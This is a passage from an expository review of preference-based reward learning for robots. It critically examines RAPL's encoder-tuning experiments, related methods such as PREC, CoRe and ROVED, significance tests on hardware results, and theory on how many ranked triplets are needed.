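Pooling people's answers is harder than pooling recordings, because people want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one chatbot user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A reward shared between them scores the two replies about equally, so it helps neither user.

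An uneven split can be worse for the minority. If 70% of users prefer behavior A to B, the Bradley-Terry model fits their answers best when A's reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A policy that maximizes this reward will choose A every time, so the 30% who prefer B never get it.

Training a separate reward for every user avoids this but leaves each one with very little data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called PREC. They first train one encoder for all users, without preference labels, to predict how the body's state will change in the next step given its current state and action. They then freeze the encoder and use the human labels to train only small networks, called heads, that turn its embeddings into rewards, with one head for each group of like-minded users.

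The groups emerge during training. Users label short stretches of behavior as good or bad, and the software assigns each user to the head that best explains those labels. Suppose a user has given three labels. One head gives each label a probability of 0.8, so the probability of all three is 0.51. Another gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the probability of all three is 0.13. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the user belongs to the first is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.13), or about 80%. The user joins that group, the heads learn from their new members, and the process repeats. Every head also learns a little from other groups, so the head of a small group doesn't overfit.

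PREC thus reverses RAPL's use of human feedback. Kim and colleagues argue that noisy labels should stay out of the encoder. They also have a practical reason for using a few groups. In the United States, a powered leg exoskeleton for medical use needs software validation and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden if each user had a different policy.

In tests with 30 simulated users and 50 or 100 labels each, sharing three or five rewards among the users satisfied them better on average than giving them all the same reward or each their own. The least satisfied 30% also did better. The pattern largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Pretraining the encoder raised average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.64 to 0.77 for a one-legged hopper, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 for a running body called HalfCheetah.

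The tasks were simulated walking and running, and the encoder received positions and speeds instead of images. Nearly all of these inputs describe the body's movement, so predicting movement is a sensible way to decide what the encoder should keep. With camera images, PREC's encoder would have the same problems as learning from video alone. If the frozen encoder has discarded the distance between two objects, a reward head trained on its output can't learn to reward that distance, however many labels it gets.

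### Letting a vision-language model do the comparing

A vision-language model can also supply the comparisons. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave one a written goal and two images from the robot's practice. The model first described how well each image met the goal, then picked the better image or reported no clear difference. The researchers trained an ordinary reward network on these answers. On six of seven simulated tasks, the resulting policies matched or outperformed policies trained on comparisons from the benchmark's own reward.

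On all seven tasks, asking for a comparison worked better than asking for a score. Rewarding the similarity between an image and the written goal solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also describes such similarity rewards as noisy. It trains the policy directly on the vision-language model's comparisons, without a reward model.

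At the end of 2024, Tian and colleagues thought that AI-generated feedback, already common for chatbots, could not be applied directly to robots because suitable open models were lacking. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) has since used such feedback to build a robot's reward, which is the sum of two parts. A language model writes several versions of the first part as code, and the system keeps the version that agrees with the most comparisons. A network learns the second part from images, using a vision-language model's comparisons of whole videos.

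The code and the learned reward make up for each other's weaknesses. On a button-pressing task, policies succeeded 59% of the time with the code alone, 9% with the learned reward alone and 100% with both. Over seven simulated tasks, CoRe averaged 99.0%, almost the same as the benchmark's handwritten reward (99.3%) and far above RL-VLM-F (56.8%). It used 500 comparisons per task, while RL-VLM-F used 5,000, and a training run cost about 37 cents in model fees. On a real arm, its policy hammered in a nail in 80% of attempts, compared with 35% for RL-VLM-F.

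Averaged over ten tasks, the model labeled 51.5% of the video comparisons behind these results correctly and 15.0% incorrectly, and it expressed no preference on the other 33.5%. When it did choose, it was right about 77% of the time. A choice counted as correct if the model picked the video in which the task was closer to completion, so this figure does not measure agreement with a particular person.

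That difference matters most for the pairs the system discards. If two videos both end with the chips on the plate, the model may rate them equally, so the system leaves them out of the training data. But a user who cares how the robot gripped the bag would have clearly preferred one, and that comparison would have been the most informative.

Both systems also hide the robot. Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent in three of their tasks, and Ni and colleagues did the same with the arm or gripper in images for the reward model. This manual step removes a major distractor, but it also hides how the robot holds things. A reward network trained on such images can't learn a preference about grip unless the grip visibly changes the object.

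Users can add a preference to the written goal if they can put it into words. For preferences they recognize only when they see the videos, the model can rely only on its training. Its mistakes are also harder to average out than a tired person's, because a model that misses a detail in one pair is likely to miss it in other pairs too. Both papers warn that such biases can pass into the reward and the policy.

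### What remains for one user's rankings

Robometer and CoRe reduce the need to ask people whether the drawer is open or the cloth is folded. People can instead judge differences between successful attempts, such as where the gripper holds the bag or whether two objects travel together.

Learning such a preference doesn't always require a new encoder. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) models each user's reward as a weighted sum of features of the robot's behavior and estimates the weights from that user's rankings. If grip position is already one of the features, a few rankings may be enough to estimate its weight. Robometer's internal layers may well contain such features, but Liang and colleagues didn't test whether these features predict one user's ranking of successful videos.

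If the feature is missing, the encoder has to change, and RAPL's tuning of the last layer may not change it enough. A weighted sum of the 512 frozen features that feed into that layer would fail in the same cases, but it would need only 512 weights and no expert videos. Adding a missing feature means training earlier layers, and 20 rankings are probably too few for that.

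## Is it the encoder that makes the difference?

RAPL differs from competing methods in several ways, so its success alone doesn't show that the tuned encoder is responsible. Most of the evidence comes from simulations by Tian and colleagues, who began with two tasks in the X-MAGICAL world. In the avoiding task, the one with the forbidden zone, the ground-truth reward was minus the object's distance from the goal, with another 2 points subtracted whenever the object was too close to the zone. The grouping task was a simpler version of pushing two objects together.

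RAPL and direct reward learning used the same 150 rankings of three videos each. The TCC encoder learned from 500 demonstrations, and its reward was the negative distance to an image of the finished task. With RAPL's reward, policies succeeded about 80% of the time on the avoiding task and 60% on the grouping task, roughly as often as with the ground-truth reward. TCC gave high rewards to videos in which the agent made progress but broke the user's rule. Direct reward learning came closer to RAPL here and scored most of the example videos similarly.

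In the avoiding task, RAPL reached 70% success after 10 rounds of training, while the ground-truth reward needed 100. This speed probably comes from the expert videos, because no encoder can capture the preference better than the formula that defines it. The videos show a way around the zone, whereas the formula only deducts points once the object is too close. Some of RAPL's performance may therefore have little to do with tuning the encoder.

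The X-MAGICAL experiments can't show how much difference the encoder makes, because TCC differed from RAPL both in its encoder and in how it turned embeddings into a reward, and direct reward learning used no expert videos.

### The same reward with different encoders

To separate the two, Tian and colleagues next changed only the encoder, keeping the optimal transport reward and the ten expert videos. They used the pushing task with the simulated Franka arm, a common research robot, whose owner wanted the objects kept together. The alternative encoders were MVP, MVP tuned on images from the task, R3M, TCC, and a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They also included direct reward learning in the comparison.

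RAPL's policy succeeded about 70% of the time, as did the policy trained on the ground-truth reward. After the same amount of training, every other policy succeeded about 10% of the time or less.

The ImageNet encoder is the most informative comparison, because RAPL starts from the same network with the same weights. The rankings changed only the last layer, and that was enough to turn an almost useless reward into one as good as the ground truth. The comparison with MVP is less clean, since MVP has a different architecture. But the results with the tuned version of MVP suggest that training on pictures of this particular table isn't enough, because it had trained on them without rankings and the arm still failed. The arm also failed with TCC, which had trained on 500 demonstrations of the task.

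Tian and colleagues also measured how well each reward followed the ground truth within a video. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rewards put the frames in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. These averages over 100 videos cover the Franka arm and a Kuka arm, which the encoders tuned on Franka videos had never seen:

| Reward | Franka | Kuka |
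|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward learning | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Optimal transport with tuned MVP | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Optimal transport with R3M | 0.03 | −0.14 |
| Optimal transport with ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Optimal transport with MVP | −0.10 | 0.02 |

RAPL has the highest correlations, but they don't explain the size of its lead in policy success. A correlation of 0.47 was enough for RAPL to train a successful policy on the Kuka arm, while 0.38 was not enough for direct reward learning on the Franka arm. One reason may be that the correlation is computed within each video separately. Adding 10 points to the reward for every frame of a bad video would leave its correlation unchanged, but the policy would learn to prefer that video to a good one.

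Other experiments confirm that agreement with the ground truth is a poor predictor of how well a policy will perform. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* compared two TCC encoders on the original X-MAGICAL sweeping task. One was trained on a mix of good and bad videos, and the other aligned only videos of similar quality. The first ordered new videos better, with a Kendall's τ of 0.61 against 0.52. But the agent trained with the first couldn't get a single block near the target, while the agent trained with the second did well. The success rates of RAPL's policies are therefore stronger evidence than its correlations.

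The rivals' near-zero success might have a cause other than the encoder, since optimal transport with an untuned encoder doesn't always fail. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) used an ImageNet network, somewhat larger than RAPL's, and two expert videos for each of nine simulated manipulation tasks. With the ordinary transport reward, the arm pressed a button in 89% of attempts and opened a window in 54%, but never got a basketball to the hoop. When the discount factor γ was lowered from 0.99 to 0.9, with the same encoder, success rose to 77% with the basketball and fell to 22% with the window.

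A failure can thus depend on a training setting that suits one reward and not another. Tian and colleagues used the same settings for every reward, which is fair in one sense but leaves open whether other settings would have helped some of the competing rewards. They did rule out weak training for direct reward learning, because its policy earned more and more of the learned reward while its true success stayed near zero.

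### Why TCC pays for pushing one object

Tian and colleagues attribute TCC's failure to the mistake described earlier: one object at the goal already looks like progress.

A small example shows that the encoder can lose the preference completely. Let each object's progress run from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, and suppose the two objects move together in every demonstration, so that their progress in three successive frames is (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1). An encoder that outputs the average of the two numbers gives 0, ½ and 1. This distinguishes the stages perfectly, so TCC has nothing to correct. If a robot then pushes the objects one at a time, their progress is (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but the embeddings are again 0, ½ and 1. The transport cost is therefore zero, the lowest possible, even though the owner dislikes this behavior.

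An encoder that tracks only the first object would also pass TCC's test. With that encoder, a robot could leave the second object where it was and still get a perfect score. The gap between the objects would reveal both robots' failures, but it never changes in these demonstrations, so it doesn't help to tell one stage from another.

RAPL's videos ranged from very bad to very good, so some showed separated objects, and those ranked lower. RAPL may therefore have gained as much from the variety of its videos as from the rankings. But variety alone is unlikely to be enough, since the TCC encoder that Mattson, Aribandi and Brown trained on mixed videos was useless as a reward. TCC assumes that every video passes through the same stages, which isn't true of failed attempts.

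Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference from the X-MAGICAL task to check that TCC worked when only progress mattered. TCC with 500 demonstrations then reached about the same final success rate as RAPL with 150 rankings, although RAPL's training was steadier. So TCC was a sound baseline in X-MAGICAL, and it failed on the original task because of the grouping preference.

They didn't repeat the check with the Franka arm, though it would have been worth doing for all five encoders. If optimal transport with R3M can't teach the arm to push two objects to a goal in any manner, we can learn little about preferences from its failure to group them.

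### Reading the attention maps

Tian and colleagues also mapped which parts of a camera image contribute most to each encoder's embedding. For RAPL, these are the objects, the point of contact and the goal region. For direct reward learning, they are the robot arm and the background. With twice as many rankings, the maps for direct reward learning shift toward the objects but still highlight the arm.

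This fits the idea that direct reward learning relied on irrelevant features. But the way the maps are built limits what we can conclude from them. Tian and colleagues draw each map by applying the last layer to the features at each location in a coarse grid, before the network averages them over the whole image, and plotting the mean of the resulting 32 numbers.

The mean can hide a large contribution. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The arm contributes (3, −3) and an object contributes (1, 1). The means are 0 and 1, so the arm looks dark and the object bright, even though the arm's contribution is three times as long. If we reverse the sign of the second number in every embedding, all the distances stay the same, so the reward doesn't change. But the arm now contributes (3, 3) and the object (1, −1), so the map shows a bright arm and a dark object.

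Two encoders that produce identical rewards can therefore have opposite maps. A map of how much the reward changes when each patch is covered would avoid this problem. Even then, a bright object wouldn't show whether the encoder had registered its position, shape or color. The maps that Tian and colleagues published also cover only a few frames. They illustrate the explanation, but the main evidence for it has to come from the policies' success rates.

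### Moving the reward to another body

If rankings teach the encoder about objects instead of the robot, the reward should still work on a different robot. Tian and colleagues trained the encoder on videos of one robot and used the reward to train another, with no new rankings. In X-MAGICAL, they transferred the reward from a short stick to a gripper for avoiding, and from the short stick to a medium stick for grouping. In the manipulation task, they transferred it from the Franka arm to the Kuka arm. In each case, RAPL's policy did about as well as one trained on the ground-truth reward, while the other methods hardly scored above zero.

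The Kuka test is more demanding than the stick test, since a stick of another length looks much like the first. In the examples Tian and colleagues show, the reward matches frames of the Kuka arm to an expert video of the Franka arm. If the embedding had depended mainly on the arm's appearance, every Kuka frame would have been far from every expert frame, and good and bad attempts would have scored about equally. The fall in correlation from 0.59 to 0.47 suggests that the embedding still depends somewhat on the arm, but not enough to spoil the policy. The Kuka test is stronger evidence than the attention maps are that the encoder mostly ignores the robot.

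In the grouping task, success rose from about 60% with the short stick to about 80% with the medium one. The first paper reports this as a 33% improvement and the extended version as 20%. Both are right, since 20 percentage points are a third of 60. As Tian and colleagues point out, a longer stick can hold two objects together more easily, so any sound reward should produce better results with it. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the reward became more accurate, but the transfer does show that the reward didn't limit the new agent to the clumsier movements of the old one.

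### What else was different

Real people, unlike the simulated user, would make mistakes in their rankings, so the success rates are probably optimistic. The error-free rankings can't explain RAPL's lead over direct reward learning, because both used them. In later tests on a real arm, a person supplied the rankings, and Tian and colleagues found that RAPL still did better than the other learned rewards.

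The policies got the objects' true positions from the simulator, so none of them could fail because of a poor view of the table. This makes the comparison of rewards cleaner, but it also means the 70% success rate doesn't estimate how often a robot working from camera images would succeed.

TCC had 500 demonstrations and RAPL had 150 rankings, but these numbers aren't directly comparable. A demonstration shows someone doing the task properly, while a ranking requires someone to judge three existing videos. TCC had plenty of examples, but its problem was that none of them showed what the owner disliked.

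The ten expert videos are a more serious confound, because direct reward learning didn't have them. Every encoder in the Franka experiment did, so they don't affect the comparison between encoders. Tian and colleagues drew the expert videos from the same collection as the ranked ones, so RAPL didn't need new recordings, but it did need to know which ten were excellent. In a collection of 100 videos, knowing that ten are better than all the rest provides 900 comparisons, six times the number of rankings that direct reward learning received. Adding those comparisons to its training data would have been an easy way to make the test fair.

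The two rewards also differ in what they can express. Because Tian and colleagues trained only the last layer in both methods, the score in direct reward learning is a weighted sum of 512 fixed features. A weighted sum can favor more or less of a feature, but not a particular amount. RAPL's distance can, because a frame scores best when its features match an expert's and worse when they are higher or lower. Direct reward learning may have failed partly because no weighted sum of those features could express the right score.

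### The experiment that is missing

Seen this way, direct reward learning was the ImageNet encoder with a trained score on top. The Franka results then fill three places in a table of four:

| Features | Reward from distance to expert videos | Reward from a trained score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untuned | About 10% or less | About 10% or less |
| Tuned on rankings by RAPL | About 70% | Not tested |

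The left-hand column is good evidence that the distance reward needed the tuned encoder to work. The empty cell must be filled to tell whether the encoder is valuable in itself or only together with the expert videos. That would mean freezing RAPL's encoder and training a small network, called a reward head, on the encoder's 32 output numbers to reproduce the same 150 rankings. This would require no further human effort.

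If the new reward worked, most of RAPL's advantage over direct reward learning would come from the encoder, and users could do without expert videos. If it failed, the advantage would have to come largely from those videos or from the distance formula. The head should have at least one hidden layer, because a weighted sum of the 32 numbers is also a weighted sum of the original 512 features. Without a hidden layer, the head couldn't express anything that direct reward learning couldn't, although it would have fewer weights to learn.

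Mattson, Aribandi and Brown ran an experiment that bears on the distance formula. They kept a reward based on squared distance to a goal embedding g, but trained the encoder φ directly on pairwise comparisons of videos, so that the reward for a frame s was

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖²

The policies performed almost exactly like those from ordinary direct reward learning, because the encoder can learn to output g plus any function of the state. If φ(s) = g + ψ(s), then g cancels and the reward is −‖ψ(s)‖², a freely learned score that can't be positive. Writing a reward as a distance therefore doesn't help if the encoder learns to fit that distance to the answers. In RAPL, the rankings train distances between videos, and the expert videos are used only after the encoder has stopped changing. The reward head would test whether that separation is what helps.

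### Attempts by other researchers

The same work by Mattson, Aribandi and Brown comes closest to an independent test of RAPL, and the result was poor. They trained an encoder on ranked triplets from three X-MAGICAL agents and used it to reward a fourth, the medium stick. The dataset had 200 training videos from each agent, made by adding random actions to good policies. Direct reward learning used 5,000 comparisons, while the triplet encoder trained for 4,000 steps with 32 triplets per step, or 128,000 draws in all.

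| Method | Pairs of new videos ordered correctly | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward learning | 85% | Good |
| TCC within groups of similar quality | 71% | Good |
| Ranked triplets | 67% | Poor |

The researchers call the failure surprising, given RAPL's earlier results, and suggest two causes, the mixed quality of the videos and their use of straight-line distance instead of optimal transport. Video quality alone seems unlikely to explain the failure, because the videos in RAPL's experiments also ranged from bad to good. The researchers' reward also compared each frame with an average goal embedding instead of matching whole videos, and their triplets mixed agents of different shapes, which Tian and colleagues never tried in training.

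The triplet formula they print also differs from RAPL's. RAPL compares the best video's distance to the middle one with its distance to the worst. The printed formula compares the middle video's distance to the best with its distance to the worst. Suppose the three videos end with 3, 1 and 0 blocks in the target zone, and an encoder places them at those positions on a line. RAPL's formula compares distances of 2 and 3 and gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.73. The printed formula compares 2 and 1 and gives it 0.27, so training would make this accurate encoder worse. The error may be only in the text, but if the code uses the same formula, it could account for much of the failure.

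With so many differences, the test doesn't refute RAPL, but it does show that training on ranked triplets doesn't work reliably in every system. The success of the grouped version of TCC, which needed only about 600 ratings, one per video, suggests that people's judgments of quality can improve an encoder in forms other than triplets.

A baseline that *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) attributes to Tian and colleagues earned on average 4% of the expert's return on ten simulated tasks. The baseline borrows only their optimal transport reward and uses an untuned ImageNet encoder, so this isn't a failed replication. With the same encoder, a different rule for comparing the videos raised the average to 50%. The demonstrations ran at uneven speed, which puts optimal transport at a disadvantage, but the size of the change shows that the encoder can't be the only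 thing that matters.

Experiments that vary both parts also suggest that the encoder matters, but so does the method that uses it. When Luu and colleagues swapped encoders in their method for spreading a few labels over many clips, networks trained on video generally did better than R3M and than CLIP, which was trained on images and captions. When they kept the encoder and replaced optimal transport with simpler measures of similarity, the results got worse. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns a reward by predicting how far apart in time two frames are, replaced its pretrained image network with one trained from scratch. Its performance fell, but it still did better than two rival methods whose networks were also trained from scratch.

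No matching rule can recover something the encoder has missed. In one task in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, an arm had to put a brown block into a hole in a table of nearly the same color. The arm learned to copy the expert's movements and finished with its hand in the right place, but it never picked up the block. It failed this way with the ordinary transport reward and with two improved versions, probably because the encoder hardly registered the block. Nobody appears to have tested whether rankings would have fixed this. Nor does anyone appear to have independently repeated RAPL's Franka experiment with both its tuned encoder and its transport reward.

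## How many human answers are needed?

A person has limited time to rank videos, so RAPL's 70% success rate in the pushing task is more useful if it takes 25 rankings than if it takes 1,000. Tian and colleagues retrained the encoder on smaller sets of rankings and measured the simulated Franka arm's success rate each time.

| Rankings | Success | Gain per extra ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | |
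| 50 | 58% | 0.52 points |
| 100 | 65% | 0.14 points |
| 150 | 70% | 0.10 points |

With the untuned ImageNet encoder, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time or less, so the first 25 rankings added at least 35 percentage points, an average of at least 1.4 per ranking. Later rankings added much less, but success had little room to rise further, because the policy trained on the ground-truth reward also stopped at about 70%. The curve therefore doesn't show whether the encoder had stopped improving.

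Direct reward learning had failed with 150 rankings, so the researchers doubled the number to 300. They report that its policy improved slightly, and that RAPL still outperformed it "by 75% with 50% less training data". This most likely means that direct reward learning's success rate was 75% lower than RAPL's 70%, or about 18%. The gap can't be 75 percentage points, because RAPL succeeded only 70% of the time. If RAPL had succeeded 1.75 times as often, direct reward learning would have risen from 10% to 40%, which is far more than a slight improvement. If the rate was about 18%, RAPL did better with 25 rankings than direct reward learning did with 300.

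"Half the data" describes the two amounts that the researchers happened to test. A better measure of efficiency would be the number of rankings each method needs to reach the same success rate, but direct reward learning never came close enough to RAPL's success rate to make that comparison.

### Twenty rankings on a real arm

The hardware study by Tian and colleagues used real human rankings in three tasks. In the first, the user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, without touching the inside and contaminating the water. In the second, the robot had to hold a fork by the handle instead of the tines and put it gently into a bowl. In the third, it had to hold a bag of chips by its edges.

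The robot started with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a motion through a series of small corrections. Different noise can produce different motions, so a policy trained on 100 demonstrations in several styles can grip the same bag in several ways. The researchers filmed the robot running this policy in varied scenes. RAPL then used the user's 20 rankings of these videos to generate 200 synthetic ones.

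Direct preference optimization used these to change the policy. Each training example has a starting image, a preferred motion a⁺ and a rejected motion a⁻. The method compares how likely each motion is under the current policy π with how likely it was under the original policy π_ref:

P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = x⁺ / (x⁺ + x⁻), where x = (π(a) / π_ref(a))^α

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward. Suppose the original policy grips the edge of the bag 40% of the time and the middle 60%. Before training, both ratios are 1, so P is 0.5. If training raises the edge grip to 70% and lowers the middle grip to 30%, the ratios become 1.75 and 0.5. With α = 1, P is then 0.78.

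Training changes the policy to raise P, and α controls how far the policy moves. With α = 0.1, the same shift only brings P to 0.53, so the policy has to move further from the demonstrations to fit the answer equally well. (The formula in the paper puts the wrong motion in one of the ratios and maximizes a negative logarithm, which would favor the rejected motions. Both are probably misprints.)

The researchers tested each policy in 15 random arrangements of the scene. For each arrangement, they sampled 100 motions, condensed them into four typical ones and ran the most likely one. The user graded the result as good or bad, and the policy's score is the share of good results.

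| Source of the rankings for the policy | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| A person | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Direct reward learning | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct reward learning | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Optimal transport with TCC | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
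| Optimal transport with R3M | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Optimal transport with MVP | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |

### Which differences exceed chance

Fifteen attempts per policy are too few to detect small differences. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two equally good policies would score at least as far apart as observed. When the scores are near the middle of the range, they must differ by at least seven successes for this probability to fall below 5%.

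With the cup, RAPL's policy succeeded 12 times and the original policy three times, which would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. RAPL's lead over direct reward learning with the same 20 rankings is also clear in this task. With the fork and the chips, RAPL's improvement on the original policy could be luck, since the probability is about 13% or more in both cases. Its only clear lead in both of these tasks is over R3M. (The published scores are rounded, so 0.7 can mean 10 or 11 successes. For the fork, the comparisons with TCC and with 20-ranking direct reward learning pass or fail depending on the rounding.)

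The evidence is stronger when we combine the three tasks. RAPL has at least 29 successes in 45 attempts, compared with 12 for the original policy and at most 13 for direct reward learning with 20 rankings. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. RAPL's leads over the three video encoders are also statistically significant at the 5% level, but its lead over direct reward learning with 60 rankings, which had 22 or 23 successes, is not.

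The test accounts only for chance variation between attempts. A different set of 20 rankings could have produced a different encoder, which would shift all the results for a task at once.

### What "five times less" counts

Tian and colleagues report that RAPL needs one-fifth as much human preference data. This compares RAPL's 20 rankings with the 100 that a person labeled by hand, and the two policies have the same average score. The larger version of direct reward learning used 60 rankings, three times as many as RAPL. RAPL outscored that version by 0.1 for the cup, 0.1 for the fork and 0.3 for the chips. Tripling the rankings had not helped direct reward learning with the chips.

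The comparison with hand labeling isn't quite even, because the policy trained on 200 synthetic rankings in one case and 100 human rankings in the other. A policy trained on the 20 human rankings alone would also have been a useful comparison. A ranking of three videos contains three pairs, so if the videos in each set start from the same scene, 20 rankings provide 60 training examples without any reward model.

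The saving in time may also be smaller than fivefold. Collecting 200 rankings took about a day, but people in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At that speed, 200 answers would take about a quarter of an hour. Most of the day presumably went into running the arm and resetting the scene, which synthetic rankings still require because RAPL's reward needs videos to score.

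### Where the rest of the information comes from

Each training example in RAPL records whether the second or third video is closer to the best one, so 25 answers carry at most 25 bits. Three videos can be ranked in six ways, so even 25 full rankings carry at most 65 bits. The layer that RAPL tunes has 512 × 32 = 16,384 weights, so the answers can't determine them all.

Most of the information must come from pretraining on photographs, which supplies the 512 features. The user's rankings only have to change the features' relative importance. If a preference depends on three equally important features, there are about 22 million ways to choose them, and 25 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about 34 million possibilities. In principle, 25 correct answers could therefore be enough if each rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

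Random triplets will be much less efficient, but the encoder only has to rank the robot's attempts well enough to train a policy, not identify the features exactly.

The expert videos also provide information. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten videos out of 100, so knowing which ten are the best provides up to 44 bits, more than 25 yes-or-no answers can provide.

Mistakes reduce the information in each answer. If a person answers wrongly 10% of the time, a yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and 25 answers carry at most about 13 bits. At an error rate of 25%, 25 answers carry fewer than five bits. A real user would therefore probably need more rankings than the simulated one to reach the same point on the curve.

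RAPL's pretrained features also help explain why it needs fewer answers than SIRL, which had to learn its features from the 1,000 similarity answers that Bobu and colleagues collected.

### How many triplets fix a representation

Mathematicians have studied a stricter version of the problem, in which the answers must determine where every item lies relative to the others. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) proved in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* that placing n items in d dimensions takes at least on the order of d n log n answers about which of two items is closer to a third.

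They argue by adding one item at a time. Suppose three videos already lie at 0, 2 and 6 on a line, and we want to place a fourth. If we rank the three by how close they are to the new video, the ranking can change only at the midpoints between them, 1, 3 and 4. These midpoints divide the line into four sections, so only four of the six rankings can occur, and two well-chosen questions are enough to find the right one. We can first ask whether the new video is closer to the one at 0 or the one at 6. If it is closer to 6, we then ask whether it is closer to 2 or 6.

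With k videos in d dimensions, the number of possible orders grows roughly as k to the power 2d. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so placing the next video takes a number of answers proportional to d log k. Adding this up over all n videos gives a total proportional to d n log n. For 100 videos in two dimensions, this is about 1,300 answers, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, compared with 485,100 possible questions.

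Random questions are much less efficient. If the new video lies at 3.5, we need the answers to the questions about the midpoints 3 and 4, and the question about 1 then adds nothing. When there are many videos, only a few of the possible questions mark the edges of the right section, and a random selection is unlikely to include them all until it includes nearly every question. As a result, the number of answers needed grows with n³.

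RAPL chooses its triplets at random in the simulations, but it doesn't need to get every triplet right. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number of random triplets needed to predict new ones with a fixed, small error rate is proportional to n × d, or to n² if that is smaller. For 100 videos and 32-number embeddings, n × d is 3,200, again ignoring constant factors.

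That result allows each video's embedding to be anywhere, whereas RAPL computes embeddings from fixed features. Jain, Mason and Nowak studied this second case in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (2017). If the items vary equally in all directions, the number of triplets needed is roughly the number of features times the number of dimensions, however many items there are. For RAPL this is 512 × 32, which is also its number of weights. The three researchers also found that, in the worst case, a distance that depends on only a few features is hardly any easier to learn than one that depends on all of them.

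The success with 25 rankings is consistent with this, because videos of one robot at one table don't vary equally in 512 directions. If they vary mainly in five directions, two of which matter to the user, the same product is only 10. Jain and colleagues' general bound depends on how the features are spread. Their analysis requires more items than features, so it would not cover a set of 60 videos, but *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) removes that requirement and extends the theory to nonlinear distances.

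These results suggest that the number of rankings RAPL needs depends on how varied the videos are. Twenty-five rankings may be enough for two objects on a bare table but far too few for a kitchen where the lighting, dishes and camera angle change.

### When software answers most of the questions

Direct reward learning often needs thousands of answers, even in simulation. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number with a system called ROVED. A small vision-language network scores how well each image matches a written instruction such as "open the door". Adding up the scores for each of two clips and comparing the totals produces a quick but unreliable preference.

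ROVED then checks this preference against the reward model it is training:

- If the two roughly agree, ROVED accepts the label.
- If the reward model gives the label a probability below about 0.1%, ROVED reverses it.
- In between, the pair can go to a more reliable judge, either a person or a large vision-language model.

The judge's answers train the reward model and also adjust two small layers on top of the vision-language network, so its later labels improve.

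ROVED matched PEBBLE, an earlier system that learns only from the judge's answers, on eight simulated tasks. It needed at least 50% fewer answers on most of them, and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When ROVED started with a network it had already adjusted on a related task, it needed as few as 2,500 answers to match PEBBLE with 25,000. At four seconds per answer, that would reduce 28 hours of work to less than three.

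ROVED still collects 250 answers before it starts its regular training, which is more than RAPL's largest budget. But RAPL also uses expert videos, and the two systems faced different tasks, so the numbers don't show which is more efficient.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried sending random pairs to the judge. This worked less well than sending the uncertain ones, but it could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of answers. So the automatic labels probably account for a good part of the reduction in answers needed, and choosing uncertain pairs adds to it.

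Like CoRe, ROVED can miss personal preferences. If the vision-language network's labels don't reflect how the robot grips the chips, a reward model trained on them will tend to predict the same labels, so ROVED will accept them without the user's input.

### Choosing better questions

Another way to save answers is to ask more useful questions. The standard method keeps a set of possible rewards that fit the answers so far, and for each new question it calculates how much the answer should narrow them down:

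information gain = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

H is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits, which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose a robot is carrying a knife, and its user is equally likely to want the knife kept away from people or not to care. The user compares two videos, and the robot passes close to a person in only one of them. A user who wants the knife kept away has a 90% chance of preferring the wider path, and a user who doesn't care has a 50% chance. The average is 70%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.88 bits. If the robot knew which kind of user it had, the uncertainty would average 0.73 bits, so the gain is 0.15 bits.

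If the two videos were almost identical, both theories would predict 50%. The answer would be as uncertain as possible, but the gain would be zero because the answer couldn't favor either theory. A robot that asks about whichever pair is hardest to predict can waste many questions on near-identical videos.

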